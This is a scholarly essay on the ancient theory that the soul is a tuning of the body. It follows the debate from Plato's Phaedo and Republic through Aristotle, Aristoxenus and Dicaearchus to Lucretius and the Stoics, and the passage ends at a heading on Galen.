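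To refute the harmony theory, Socrates would have to find someone who refrains from drinking even though their bodily parts, taken together, favour it. The difference is easier to see side by side, with positive numbers for influences towards drinking and negative numbers for influences against it.

| Case | Thirst | Bodily inhibition | Separate soul | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in | +5 | −3 | 0 | +2 | Drinks |
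| Resisting, if the soul is a tuning | +5 | −7 | 0 | −2 | Refrains |
| Resisting, if the soul is a separate thing | +5 | −3 | −4 | −2 | Refrains |

The person who gives in and the person with the separate, resisting soul have the same bodily state, +5 and −3, but their souls differ, as Caston's schema requires. But somebody watching a thirsty man push away a cup would see the same thing whether a bodily inhibition of 7 or a separate soul had stopped him. You could tell the two apart only by measuring every influence in his body. Socrates' only evidence is everyday self-control, which fits both accounts equally well.

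Caston, citing Taylor and David Bostock, who wrote a book on the dialogue, suggests that Simmias should perhaps have described the conflict as one between different parts of the body. Manuwald explains how this might work with hot, cold, wet and dry. The right mixture could keep the body alive while leaving these opposed qualities some room to struggle with one another, and that struggle could appear as an ability to resist certain desires. He adds that Simmias allows only one right mixture, which leaves no such room, and concludes that Socrates refutes at most a very simple and rigid form of the theory.

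That rigid form cannot explain changes of mood, which is a worse problem than self-control. If the mixture never varied during a person's life, it could not explain why anyone is calm in the morning and furious at night, whether or not they resist their fury. The harmony theorist therefore needs a range of mixtures, and a theory with that range can also accommodate the thirsty man who refuses to drink.

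Socrates changes what he counts as the parts during the argument. Simmias's ingredients were hot, cold, dry, wet and the like, but by the time Socrates cites Odysseus, the soul is opposing desires, passions and fears, a shift that David Gallop noticed. The example of the thirsty man partly connects the two lists, since he is hot and presumably dry. Odysseus's anger is harder to connect, because Simmias never said that the soul was made of anger and fear. Simmias could reply that these too are conditions of the blend, so that when Odysseus talks to his heart and calms himself, his body passes from one condition to another, or one tendency in it checks another. Socrates has not shown that this account is false.

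Taylor concluded that the arguments of the *Phaedo* are not decisive against any version of the harmony theory. That seems correct for this argument, at least, because a body can restrain one of its parts while doing only what its parts jointly do, whether the tuning is the composite or its structure. Taylor valued the arguments for exposing a conflict between physical determinism and an autonomous soul. If the state of the body settles whether a thirsty man drinks, then a separate soul does not settle it independently. As Taylor says, this is far from showing that determinism is false. Someone who is certain of either determinism or the autonomous soul will give up the other.

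### The thirsty man in the *Republic*

Plato returned to the thirsty man in Book IV of the *Republic* and described him differently. There Socrates starts from the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing and at the same time. Some people are thirsty yet unwilling to drink. If a single thing in them pulled both towards the drink and away from it, that would violate the principle. So the soul must contain at least two things, one that desires the drink and one that forbids it. Brown emphasises in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* that Socrates still regards the soul as one as well as many.

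Homer's line about Odysseus striking his chest also reappears in the *Republic*, as Manuwald notes. In the *Phaedo* it illustrates a soul rebuking the body, but in the *Republic* it illustrates one part of the soul rebuking another, as Odysseus's reason restrains his anger.

This raises two problems for the earlier argument. If thirst and the refusal to drink both belong to the soul, resisting thirst is no longer a case of the soul opposing the body. The more serious problem is that the soul of the *Republic* has parts and can still control itself. Socrates says there that the phrase "master of oneself" sounds absurd, because the master would also be the slave, and he explains it as a better part ruling a worse one. If that makes sense, a thing with parts can restrain one of them, and the *Phaedo* was wrong to rule this out for every composite.

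How much use a harmony theorist can make of this depends on what the parts of the soul are. Price, in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, distinguishes a strong reading from a weak one. On the strong reading, which Christopher Bobonich defends, each part is a psychological subject, rather like a small person inside the person. On the weak reading, the parts are aspects of ourselves, which we identify by characteristic mental states that tend to conflict.

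If the strong reading is right, Socrates could reply that by "soul" in the *Phaedo* he meant the reasoning subject, which has no parts of its own and opposes the appetites from outside. If the weak reading is right, the thirsty man is one person with two opposed tendencies, much like the body with a thirst of 5 and an inhibition of 7. The *Republic* would then deprive Socrates of a reason for rejecting Simmias's theory, but it would not support the theory, because its parts of the soul are not quantities of heat or moisture.

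Scholars also disagree about whether, in the *Phaedo*, the body itself feels the thirst. Obdrzalek lists several passages, including this one, in which Plato seems to give the body appetites and even beliefs. She is inclined to agree with Bostock, Ebrey and others that the body only causes sensations in the soul, which then lead the soul to misguided desires and beliefs. Other scholars think Plato means that the body itself has such states.

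Socrates faces a difficulty whether or not bodies can have desires. If a body can want a drink, Simmias may ask why it could not also want to refrain. If only souls can want things, then the thirsty man's desire and his refusal are both in his soul. The soul might still count as resisting an influence from the body, but it would have to contain two opposed desires at once. That is hard to reconcile with the affinity argument's claim that the soul is uniform and unlike anything composite.

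Manuwald doubts that anyone can settle whether Plato saw these weaknesses, but Plato gives his readers some encouragement to look for them. Just before he answers Simmias, Socrates warns his friends that a man about to die may argue to convince himself. He asks them to resist him with every argument they have, so that he does not leave his sting in them like a bee when he goes. Simmias then agrees to almost everything. A review of Ebrey's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, *Plato's Phaedo* (2024), makes the general point that when Plato's characters accept an argument too quickly, it remains an open question whether he expected an ideal reader to notice the flaw.

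### Why Socrates stays in prison

Socrates could have chosen better examples than thirst and hunger. Refusing a drink can be good for the body, and so can the training and medicine he counts among the soul's harsher punishments. A harmony theorist might even expect a well-balanced body to resist whatever would upset its balance. Socrates' own situation is much harder to explain this way. He has chosen to stay in prison when he could have escaped, and he will drink poison before the day is over. If his soul is the blend of his bodily elements, that blend is helping to destroy itself because running away would be wrong.

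This does not refute Simmias, since a composite can do things that destroy it. A lyre strung too tightly may crack its own frame, though not because it judged that cracking was best. Socrates develops this contrast a little later, while answering Cebes, and it gives him a better case than anything he says to Simmias.

In Plato's dialogue, Socrates recalls that as a young man he was eager to learn the causes of everything. He wondered whether people think with blood, air or fire, or whether the brain supplies their sensations, from which memory and opinion arise. Then he heard someone reading from a book by the philosopher Anaxagoras, who held that mind arranges and causes all things. Socrates expected the book to explain why it was best for each thing to be as it is, but when he read it, he found explanations in terms of air, ether and water.

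In Plato's account, Socrates compares this to someone who says that Socrates does everything by means of his mind, but then explains why he is sitting in prison by describing his body. His bones are hard and jointed, and his sinews can tighten and slacken, so he can bend his legs and sit. The same person might explain the conversation by talking about voice, air and hearing. Socrates objects that the real causes are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it best to stay and accept the penalty. If he had not thought so, his bones and sinews would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia, "carried thither by an opinion of what was best".

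Socrates accepts that he could not carry out his decisions without bones and sinews. Caston calls them at most a necessary condition of his being in prison. He takes Socrates to accept downward causation, as a dualist should, and to think that the explanation of behaviour always starts with the soul.

The objection to bones and sinews is a good one because they could equally well have carried Socrates to Megara, so their presence does not explain why he is still in Athens. Ebrey finds a similar thought in the theory of causes that Socrates goes on to propose, in which ordinary objects cannot explain things as Socrates wants a cause to because they can receive opposites. According to the review of his book, Ebrey disagrees with the many interpreters who think Socrates is interested only in purposes or requires every genuine cause to be related to the good. If Ebrey is right, someone who cared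 nothing about purposes could make the same objection.

In Caston's schema, Socrates' bones and sinews are a bodily state compatible with both deciding to stay and deciding to leave. This example is closer to what Socrates needed than the thirsty man was, but it still doesn't describe the total state of his body. It leaves out the blood and the brain, which the young Socrates had considered as possible seats of thought. A harmony theorist would say that if Socrates had held a different opinion, something in his body would have been different too. The passage is a strong objection to the view that anatomy alone explains a decision, but Simmias never claimed that.

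It does, however, give Simmias something to answer that the example of the thirsty man did not, because it says that the soul leads by an opinion about what is best. In the numerical example, the inhibition prevailed because 7 is more than 5, and a thirst of 8 would have prevailed for the same kind of reason. Either way, the sum of the forces in the man's body determined what he did. Socrates thinks that acting on a judgment is different in kind from being driven by an urge, and a theory that treats both as sums of forces seems to leave out that difference.

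A harmony theorist can recover some of the distinction between ruling and yielding by saying more about the forces involved. Judgments respond to reasons in a way that thirst does not. If the Athenians had cancelled the sentence that morning, Socrates would have decided to go home, but no argument, however good, would moisten a dry throat. So the theorist could say that a person is in control when the bodily states that prevail are ones that would change in response to good reasons, and perhaps that this control shows itself over years of training more than in any single refusal. The distinction would then survive without a separate soul. But Simmias never tries to explain how hot, cold, wet and dry things could combine into a state that responds to reasons.

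Socrates does not explain how an opinion moves a sinew either. Obdrzalek argues that Plato meant it literally when he described the soul as located in space, extended through the body and able to act on it by contact, and that modern readers have been too quick to treat such language as metaphor. She thinks this gives him an elegant account of how soul and body interact, but she admits that it does not fully explain how two such different substances affect each other.

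If an opinion were a state of the body, its interaction with the body would be less mysterious, because one bodily state can affect another. It would still be unclear whether Socrates' limbs stayed where they were because he held that opinion, or only because of the heat and tension that made it up. Caston notes that the premise about composites allows both possibilities. A tuning does whatever its strings do, which may mean that the tuning itself acts, or that its "doings" are just those of the strings. Deciding between these would require asking whether a lyre ever does anything because it is in tune, and nobody in the *Phaedo* asks this.

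## Aristotle's objection and the students who accepted its cost

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle took up the question that nobody asks in the *Phaedo*. He wrote that a tuning cannot originate movement, whereas almost everyone agrees that a soul can. Aristotle had studied under Plato for about twenty years before founding the Lyceum, his own school in Athens, and he too denied that the soul is a tuning. But Caston thinks their reasons differed. Plato could not accept that the state of the body fixes the state of the soul, while Aristotle, on Caston's reading, had no objection to that and rejected only the idea of a soul that does nothing. Some of Aristotle's own students adopted the theory anyway, and Caston argues that at least two of them knew it would mean accepting that the soul does nothing.

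### Thersites had a soul

Aristotle first attacked the harmony theory in the *Eudemus*, a lost dialogue modelled on the *Phaedo*. The commentator Philoponus, writing in the sixth century AD, reports two of its arguments.

One argument is that a tuning has a contrary, being out of tune, while a soul has none, so a soul is not a tuning. Parrilla Martínez (2023), in *El primer argumento contra la teoría del "alma armonía" en el Eudemo*, notes that this argument appears neither in the *Phaedo* nor in *On the Soul*. Aristotle probably had in mind that a soul is a substance, since in his scheme of categories substances such as a man or a horse have no contraries, while qualities such as heat do. But a harmony theorist thinks the soul is a condition of a substance, so Aristotle would be assuming what he needs to prove. Philoponus also saw that being out of tune might be only the absence of a tuning.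 In that sense the soul has an opposite too, the condition of matter that is not yet alive.

The other argument is better. When a body is out of tune, the result is disease, weakness or ugliness, so the body's tuning must be health, strength or beauty. But the soul is none of these, since even Thersites, the ugliest of the Greeks at Troy, had a soul.

Scholars often associate the *Eudemus* with an early period when Aristotle was still close to Plato. *Aristotle on the Soul as Harmony* (2020) uses the dialogue's treatment of the harmony theory to argue against that view. Even if there was such a period, Aristotle kept his point about health after it. He repeats in *On the Soul* that it is more appropriate to call health a harmony than to call the soul one.

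This is a serious problem for Simmias, who allowed only one right mixture. If the soul is that mixture, anyone with a fever has lost their soul. A theory that allows a range of mixtures does better, since health could be a narrower band within the range that supports life. But the soul is then the same kind of thing as health, only with looser limits, and Aristotle expects a soul to explain much more than health does. He says the absurdity is clearest when we try to explain what the soul does and undergoes, such as perceiving or getting angry, by a tuning.

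### Bone, flesh and too many souls

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle also considers two meanings of "a tuning" and thinks the soul could be neither. One is the way parts fit together, so closely that nothing of the same kind could come between them. The other is the ratio of the ingredients in a blend.

If the soul is a way of fitting bodily parts together, Aristotle asks, which parts are they? The body has many composite parts, put together in different ways, and nobody can point to the one whose composition is the mind, the ability to perceive, or desire.

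If the soul is a ratio, each person will have too many souls. Empedocles, who held that everything is a mixture of earth, water, air and fire, said that four of the eight parts of bone are fire and two are water, which leaves two for earth. He said flesh contains roughly equal amounts of all four elements. So a person would have one soul in the bones, at 4:2:2, another in the flesh, at about 1:1:1:1, and more wherever the ratio changed.

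A harmony theorist can answer this fairly easily. The tuning of a lyre is a relation between its strings, not the composition of the gut or the wood. The soul could likewise be a relation between bones, flesh, blood and the rest, so a body would have only one soul. Aristotle could still ask which relation it is. For two strings a fifth apart the answer is 3:2, but no ancient harmony theorist is known to have given a comparable answer for a living body.

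Aristotle then raises two questions against his own position. If the soul is something other than the blend, why does it disappear as soon as flesh loses its proportion? And if the separate parts do not each have a soul, what perishes when the soul departs? He leaves both questions open here. They made Simmias's theory attractive, and anyone who proposes a replacement has to answer them.

Caston classes nearly all of these criticisms as charges of *category mistake*, or putting a thing in the wrong class. He thinks they rest on too literal a reading of the comparison with a lyre and don't address its central claim, which is about how the soul depends on the body. Someone could concede that a soul isn't strictly a ratio or a composition and still hold that it depends on the body as a tuning depends on strings. This reply doesn't answer the objection about movement.

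### A tuning moves nothing

Aristotle gives the causal objection a single sentence. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Tunings do not produce movement.
2. Souls do produce movement.
3. So the soul is not a tuning.

Aristotle thinks that the soul moves an animal through some choice or thought, not by pushing the body around, and the second premise should be read that way. He makes fun of Democritus, who thought that the soul is made of tiny round atoms that drag the body along as they roll. Aristotle compares this to a comic poet's tale in which Daedalus made a wooden statue of Aphrodite move by pouring quicksilver into it. He even thinks it inexact to say that the soul is angry, which is like saying that the soul weaves or builds houses. He thinks it better to say that the person does these things *with* the soul.

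So when Aristotle denies that tunings produce movement, he must mean more than that a tuning is not an agent, since on his account the soul isn't one either. Caston takes him to mean that a tuned instrument never does anything in virtue of being tuned, and that all its effects come from the physical powers of its wood and strings. Applying this to the soul gives a more exact argument. If the soul is a tuning, then no behavior occurs in virtue of mental states. But some behavior does, so the soul is not a tuning. The first premise is in effect the charge that the harmony theory is epiphenomenalist.

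The argument is valid, but Aristotle never says why he believes that tunings do nothing, and the claim isn't obvious. In the earlier example, the two strings vibrate at 200 and 300 cycles per second. A plucked string also vibrates, more faintly, at whole multiples of its lowest frequency, so both strings can vibrate at 600. If a player plucks the lower string and then stops it with a finger, the upper string goes on ringing faintly at 600, although nobody has touched it. If the upper string has slipped to 292, its nearest multiple is 584, so it hardly responds. So the upper string seems to ring because the lyre is in tune.

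Aristotle could rightly reply that the tuning adds no power of its own. Vibrations in the air and the frame shake the upper string, and its tension, length and mass determine how it responds. But any two strings a fifth apart will behave this way, whatever their tensions and lengths, so the interval does explain something. Tunings therefore produce movement if a cause only has to make a difference to what happens, but not if it must add a power that the strings lack.

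Aristotle has to apply the same standard to souls. If he means that tunings add no power of their own, he must show that souls do add one. Everyday examples of people acting on their choices won't show that, because a harmony theorist can treat each choice as a state of the body.

### The soul as the form of a living body

In his own account, Aristotle distinguishes a thing's *matter*, which is what it is made of, from its *form*, which makes it the kind of thing it is. In a wax seal, the wax is the matter and the shape the stamp leaves is the form. In a living thing, the body is the matter and the soul is the form. He concludes that we need not ask whether soul and body are one, just as we need not ask whether the wax and its shape are one.

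The form of a living thing is closer to an ability than to a shape. If an eye were an animal, Aristotle says, sight would be its soul. An ability can exist unused. Someone who has learned grammar still knows it while thinking about something else, and a sleeping man still has a soul although he isn't seeing or thinking. Aristotle therefore defines the soul as the "first grade of actuality of a natural organized body". "First grade" means that the body has the powers of a living thing, whether or not it is using them. An organized body is one with organs suited to those powers. Even a plant has such organs, since its roots take in food as a mouth does.

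This answers the questions Aristotle had raised. The soul disappears when the flesh loses its proportion because such a body can no longer do what living bodies do. But the answer also brings his view very close to that of Simmias. A form and a tuning both belong to a body without being bodies, and a silent lyre can be in tune just as a sleeper can have the power of sight. The University of Tübingen's *Theories of the Soul in the Early Peripatos*, a research project on Aristotle's immediate followers, mentions scholars who regard Aristotle's theory as a version of the harmony theory.

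A living body differs from a lyre in at least one way. A lyre's strings are strings before anyone tunes them and remain so when they go slack, but a living body's parts depend on its soul for being what they are. Aristotle says that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye only in name, like the eye of a statue. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that a composite comes later than its components. Aristotle partly reverses this order, since for him there are no eyes, properly speaking, until there is something that can see.

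Caston adds that *On the Soul* rejects the view that the soul is an arrangement or mixture of bodily parts, but not the view that it is their organization, meaning how they function together. Still, none of this shows that a form can move anything. An axe has the power to cut only because its iron is hard and its edge is thin. If the soul's powers depend on flesh and bone in the same way, a form adds no more to the body than a tuning adds to the strings.

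### Why a plant does not fly apart

The best evidence that Aristotle thought otherwise comes from his remarks about plants. Empedocles had explained that roots grow down because earth naturally moves down, and that branches grow up because fire naturally moves up. Aristotle objects that this leaves out what keeps the plant in one piece:

1. A plant contains earth, which tends downwards, and fire, which tends upwards.
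2. If nothing counteracted these tendencies, they would tear the plant apart.
3. Plants hold together.
4. So something counteracts the tendencies, and it must be the soul.

Caston calls this the clearest evidence one could ask for that Aristotle accepted downward causation. The elements on their own would pull the plant apart, but Aristotle thinks the soul holds it together in spite of their powers. Living things age and decay when those powers begin to take over again. Simmias had said almost the opposite, that hot and cold, dry and wet hold the body together.

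The argument depends on an unstated premise, that the elements cannot hold each other in place. Opposed forces often can, as in the strings and frame of a lyre. But Aristotle thought that fire and earth naturally move away from each other, and his physics included no attraction between them that could stop this. It was therefore reasonable to look for something else that holds them together.

Chemists have since found that bonds between atoms hold the fibres of a stem together, and these bonds belong to the matter. Caston makes a similar point about the emergentists of the early twentieth century. They thought no physicist could derive the powers of chemical compounds from their ingredients, which was a sensible view until quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding. He assumes that the same is true of Aristotle's view of plants. Aristotle's reasoning was sound in form, but it started from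 an incomplete list of elementary powers.

Aristotle also leaves it unclear how a plant's soul holds its body together, since a plant has no choices or thoughts through which its soul could act. He comes nearest to an explanation when he says that fire grows for as long as it has fuel, whereas every natural whole has "a limit or ratio" that fixes how large it becomes, and that limit and ratio belong to soul. Simmias would have welcomed this remark, because Aristotle had denied that the soul is the ratio of a mixture but here recognizes the soul's work by the ratio it imposes.

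### Does the body settle the state of the soul?

Caston concludes that Aristotle was in effect an emergentist, who accepted both supervenience and downward causation. He bases the claim about downward causation on Aristotle's account of action as well as on the plant. In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle compares sinews and bones to the cables of a mechanical puppet, which make a long series of movements after one initial impulse. In an animal, the impulse is a desire combined with a thought or an appearance. The body changes at the same moment, but Aristotle describes that change as the desire's tool. Caston infers that for Aristotle some behavior has no complete physical cause.

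The evidence that the body determines the soul's states comes mainly from the emotions. At the start of *On the Soul*, Aristotle observes that people sometimes stay calm under great provocation, and at other times are enraged by something trivial because the body is already in the condition it is in during anger. They sometimes feel terror when nothing frightening is happening. Caston argues that the difference in each case is the state of the body, and that the terror is decisive because, if nothing outside prompted it, the bodily state must be enough to produce it.

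Myles Burnyeat and Robert Heinaman drew the opposite conclusion from Aristotle's example of the man enraged by trifles. They thought Aristotle was describing a man whose body is in the condition typical of anger but who is not yet angry, so the same bodily state could occur with or without anger. Caston replies that Aristotle is contrasting two bodily states, an ordinary one in which a trifle has no effect and an agitated one in which it does.

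Other scholars reject the emergentist reading more generally. Howard Robinson thinks that the body supplies necessary but not sufficient conditions for the soul. Herbert Granger has criticized the attempt to find supervenience in Aristotle. Alan Code and Julius Moravcsik take mental powers to be both basic and irreducible in Aristotle's science. Burnyeat went furthest, holding that matter, for Aristotle, is already "pregnant with consciousness" and that a philosophy of mind built on such a physics should be junked. Caston answers that no element in Aristotle's universe is alive or aware. Seeing takes place in transparent material, but only where that material is part of a working eye.

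The claim also risks being true by definition. J. L. Ackrill pointed out that if a dead body is a body only in name, then anything with a body in the proper sense trivially has a soul. Caston avoids this by appealing to matter that exists before the animal does. In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that a human being probably comes to be of necessity whenever certain matter condenses, thins, heats or cools. That matter isn't yet anyone's living body, so the soul's dependence on it isn't true by definition.

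The intellect fits this reading least well. Aristotle says that mind seems to be an independent substance that nothing can destroy, and that it alone can exist apart from the soul's other powers. Caston replies that human thinking has no organ of its own, so it could depend on the state of the whole body, and that the separate intellect Aristotle describes later in the work is God. He may be right, but he admits that Aristotle says less about supervenience than some interpreters have supposed. His case is strong for fear and anger but much more conjectural for thought.

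### Aristoxenus and the tension of the body

Aristotle complained that the harmony theory had convinced many people despite public criticism. Its sympathizers included members of his own school, among them Strato, who defended it against Plato, and Aristoxenus of Tarentum, who wrote the most important surviving Greek works on musical theory. Cicero remarks in *Tusculan Disputations* (45 BC) that Aristoxenus did not stray from his own art when he turned to the soul.

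According to Cicero, Aristoxenus said that the soul is a tension of the body, like the tuning of a lyre, and that the nature and configuration of the whole body produce various movements as a lyre produces notes. Caston infers from other reports that Aristoxenus meant a tuning of the limbs and organs. Limbs and organs are easier to compare with pegs and strings than Simmias's hot and cold, and specifying them gives some answer to Aristotle's question about which parts the soul is a composition of.

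Caston thinks this passage suggests that the soul has no effects, and that the body's nature and configuration alone produce its movements, as an instrument produces music. But Cicero's sentence also allows that Aristoxenus was a reductionist, for whom the soul acts because it is a bodily condition. If the soul is the body's tension, and the body moves as it does because of how it is strung and shaped, then the soul is part of what moves it. One Latin sentence, written nearly three centuries after Aristoxenus, is not enough evidence to settle which view he held.

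### Dicaearchus and the man from Phthia

Dicaearchus of Messene, another of Aristotle's students, set out his view in a dialogue on the soul. Cicero had the work sent to him from Athens shortly before he wrote the *Tusculan Disputations*, so his summary is probably the most reliable evidence for it. In the dialogue, an old man from Phthia called Pherecrates argues that the soul does not exist and that the word refers to nothing. He says that the power by which we act and perceive is spread evenly through every living body and cannot be separated from it. In his view, only the body exists, and it lives and perceives because of the way nature has blended it.

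Cicero and several later writers concluded that Dicaearchus had abolished the soul, and some said the same of Aristoxenus. Caston points out that this can't be right if both men also identified the soul with a tuning, because they would then have had to deny that bodies have tunings, which nobody did. He compares them to someone who says both that there are no witches and that witches are just nonconformist women. Such a person denies that anyone has magical powers but doesn't doubt that the women exist. Similarly, Pherecrates denies that there is a separate thing called the soul but never doubts that people live, perceive and act.

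A passage in Plutarch's *Against Colotes* supports this. It mentions the view that the soul has no substance of its own and that "the tempered body" has the power of thinking and living. Plutarch doesn't say whose view it is, but Caston is almost certain that it belongs to Dicaearchus. Cicero's complaint about Aristoxenus fits too. Cicero says he can see how intervals between notes make up a tuning, but not how the position of the limbs could make one in a body without a soul. This complaint would be silly if Aristoxenus thought the tuning *was* the soul, but it makes sense if he thought a well-strung body could perceive without one.

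This shows only that the two men rejected a separate soul, as Aristotle did. Caston calls them epiphenomenalists because of another passage, in Plutarch's *On Desire and Grief*. Plutarch describes people who extend belief and reasoning into the body and say that the soul is not a cause at all. They say the body brings such things about by its own quality and power, since it contains all the relevant powers within itself. If these people are Dicaearchus and Aristoxenus, they accepted Aristotle's premise that a tuning causes nothing but rejected his premise that the soul causes something.

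Whether the students were epiphenomenalists depends on what they meant by "soul". If they meant mental life as such, they were. If they meant the separate soul that Pherecrates calls an empty word, they denied only that such a thing moves the body, and they could have believed that thinking, as a power of the blended body, has effects like any other bodily power. Pherecrates speaks of a power "by which we act", which sounds more like the second view. On either reading, Caston is surely right that they disagreed with Aristotle, because they thought the body's own powers were enough to explain everything a living thing does.

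The evidence for all this is very thin. The University of Tübingen project notes that every surviving account of these theories comes from a hostile or critical source. Ancient reports also credit the theory to a Clearchus and a Deinarchus, in nearly the same words, and Caston thinks both are mistakes for Dicaearchus. The passage in *On Desire and Grief* names neither Dicaearchus nor Aristoxenus. It mentions a book attributed to Heraclides of Pontus, who believed that souls consist of light, so Caston has to argue that the book was reporting an opponent's view.

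The interpretation also depends on single words. The manuscripts of *On Desire and Grief* contain the statement that the soul is not a *cause*. The editor Max Pohlenz proposed reading *substance* instead, which would remove the most direct statement that the mental does nothing. Caston keeps *cause*, with good reason, because the whole work is about whether the body or the soul is responsible for desire and grief. For Aristoxenus, Caston himself suggests a change, to the Latin of the Christian writer Lactantius. Lactantius seems to say in one place that musicians call the sound of the strings a *harmonia*, and in another that they use the word for the tension. Changing one letter would make both passages refer to the tension.

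In the second century AD, the Platonist Atticus claimed that Dicaearchus only drew the consequences of Aristotle's theory when he did away with the soul. Caston thinks that Alexander of Aphrodisias, who defended Aristotle a generation or so later, must have known of this charge. The charge would be fair if the plant were Aristotle's only evidence that a form does more than its matter. If the elements can hold a plant together by themselves, its soul can only be its body, blended in such a way that it lives.

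## Ruling organs and emergent powers, 300 BC to AD 220

The Epicureans and the Stoics, whose schools both began in Athens around 300 BC, held that the soul is part of the body and can still rule the rest of it. They agreed with Dicaearchus that nothing incorporeal thinks or moves a limb, but they thought the soul was a particular body inside the larger one, with its commanding part in the chest. In the second century AD the physician Galen, and after him Alexander of Aphrodisias, developed the idea that a blend of elements can have kinds of powers that the elements lack.

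### Lucretius's mind in the chest

The Roman poet Lucretius put Epicurus's atomism into verse in *De Rerum Natura* (first century BC, in Leonard's 1916 translation). He describes the harmony theory as the view that the mind sits in no particular part of the body but is a condition of the whole, as health is. He thinks this is badly wrong, because mind and body often fare differently. A sick man can be cheerful and a miserable man can be physically comfortable, just as a foot can hurt while the head feels fine. And when the body lies senseless in sleep, something in it still feels joy and worry.

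The comparison with the foot weakens the argument. The states of the foot and the head are both bodily, and they vary separately because they belong to different parts. So a cheerful invalid shows only that his cheerfulness is not a condition of his whole body. It could still be a tuning of some of his parts, as two strings can stay a fifth apart after a third goes slack.

In his main argument, Lucretius observes that people often survive losing much of the body, but die at once when a few particles of heat escape and the last breath leaves the mouth. He concludes that particles of heat and wind matter far more to life than others do. The Dickinson College Commentaries explain that this means the soul is unevenly distributed through the body. Dicaearchus's character Pherecrates had claimed that the power to act and perceive is spread evenly through the body.

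The mind's survival after an amputation is a difficulty for Aristoxenus if he meant a tuning of limbs and organs, because a lyre that loses a string loses part of its tuning. Simmias avoids the problem, since his blend of hot and cold could survive the loss of a limb, though not a fatal chill. Lucretius nevertheless tells his readers to give the word "harmony" back to the musicians.

Lucretius's own theory distinguishes the mind (*animus*), in the middle of the chest, from the rest of the soul (*anima*), which extends through the limbs and obeys it. He puts the mind in the chest because people feel fear and joy there. A mild feeling stays in the mind, but a violent fear spreads to the soul in the limbs, which strikes the body, so that the person sweats, turns pale and may collapse. The mind can also wake the body and move its limbs. Lucretius argues that it must therefore be a body too, because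 it could not do this without touching the body, and only bodies can touch. He infers from the speed of thought that the mind's atoms are tiny, smooth and round.

This account at least offers an answer to a question Socrates left open: how an opinion could move a sinew. It also avoids his argument that a composite cannot oppose its own parts, because the throat and stomach are not parts of the mind that resists thirst and hunger. In the earlier numerical example, an organ in the thirsty man's chest could have supplied the 4 that a separate soul added to his inhibition.

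It is harder to explain how Odysseus checks his anger. Lucretius places anger in the mind itself and attributes it to heat, as he attributes fear to cold wind and calm to still air. Lions have more of the heat, deer more of the wind and cattle more of the air. People differ in similar ways, and although training cannot remove these tendencies, reason can weaken them enough for anyone to live a life worthy of the gods. On this account, Odysseus's anger and the reason that checks it are both in his mind. So either a composite can oppose one of its own parts, or Socrates' argument counts against Lucretius's mind in the chest as much as against a tuning.

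### The Stoic commanding part

The Stoics denied that the mind contains any such conflict. They thought the soul was *pneuma*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind* describes as a hot, fiery breath that pervades the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul*, they divided it into eight parts: the five senses, the voice, a reproductive part and the *hēgemonikon* (commanding part), which is the mind. They placed the commanding part at the heart, where it received information from the other parts and controlled both them and the body.

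The Stoics held that an adult's actions depend on assent, the mind's acceptance of an impression. A thirsty man sees a cup and has the impression that it would be good to drink. If his mind assents, he has an impulse to drink; otherwise he has none, however dry his throat is. So every voluntary action by an adult rests on a judgment, and a man who gives in to thirst has judged that he should drink.

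Plutarch reports that the Stoics explained feeling torn as a single reason turning first one way and then the other, too quickly for the person to notice. If that is right, the thirsty man in the *Republic* never both wants and refuses the drink at the same moment, and Plato's argument for dividing the soul fails because it requires him to do both at once.

Introspection cannot settle the matter, since an alternation too fast to notice would feel the same as two steady desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea highly ingenious but says the Stoics must have found it difficult to defend their broader claim that nothing independent of reason can significantly affect an adult's behavior. In the first century BC, the prominent Stoic Posidonius apparently abandoned that claim.

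Socrates' argument in the *Phaedo* does not refute the Stoics either. On their theory, the commanding part of the soul can oppose a dry throat because it is a different body from the throat, and it never has to oppose itself.

### What holds the ruler together

A ruling organ is itself a body, so its unity also needs explaining. Lucretius says that the mind contains heat, wind and air, but that these cannot produce sensation by themselves. He adds a fourth, nameless substance made of the smallest and most mobile atoms, and describes it as "the very soul of all the soul". This substance moves first and sets the others moving, and the motion then passes to the blood, the flesh and finally the bones.

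In Lucretius's account, the mind rules the body and a nameless substance rules the mind, but that substance is also a collection of atoms. He says that the soul's four ingredients mingle so closely that none can act apart from the others, and that the body holds the soul as a jar holds water, while the soul guards the body. Neither claim explains why many atoms should act as one ruler. If the body holds them together, the ruler's unity depends on the body it rules.

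Ancient critics raised a similar problem for the Stoics. Nemesius, a Christian bishop who wrote around AD 400, repeats an argument that he credits to the Platonist Ammonius. With the assumptions that Helle (2021), in *Self-Causation and Unity in Stoicism*, supplies, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every body needs something to hold it together.
2. If one thing holds a second together, and the second holds a third together, then the first also holds the third together.
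3. Nothing bodily holds itself together.
4. So if only bodies held bodies together, there would have to be an endless series of them.
5. So something incorporeal holds bodies together, and this is the soul.

The second premise is meant to exclude circles. If soul and body held each other together, as they seem to in Lucretius, each would indirectly hold itself together, which the third premise rules out.

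The Stoics rejected the third premise. The Stoic Hierocles wrote in the second century AD that every ruling power begins from itself. The breath in a stone holds its own parts together before it holds the stone together, and the breath in a plant nourishes itself before it nourishes the plant. Helle argues that breath can do this because of its tension, which the Stoics described as a movement inward and outward at once. The inward movement unifies a thing, and the outward movement gives it its qualities.

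Simplicius, a sixth-century commentator on Aristotle, saw a difficulty in this. Stoic breath is a blend of fire and air. Its outward motion comes from the fire and its inward motion from the air, so fire and air seem to be the real causes and breath their product. Helle replies that, under the Stoic theory of blending, the tension can belong to the breath in its own right even though it comes from the breath's ingredients.

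That reply would help Simmias as much as the Stoics. The Stoics regarded fire as hot and air as cold, so their ruling breath is a blend of hot and cold that opposed movements hold together, which is nearly what Simmias said the soul was. If such a blend can have a movement of its own, Socrates was wrong to think that composites always follow their components. Otherwise, the Stoics have not explained how breath holds itself together or commands a body.

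### Galen's house of bricks

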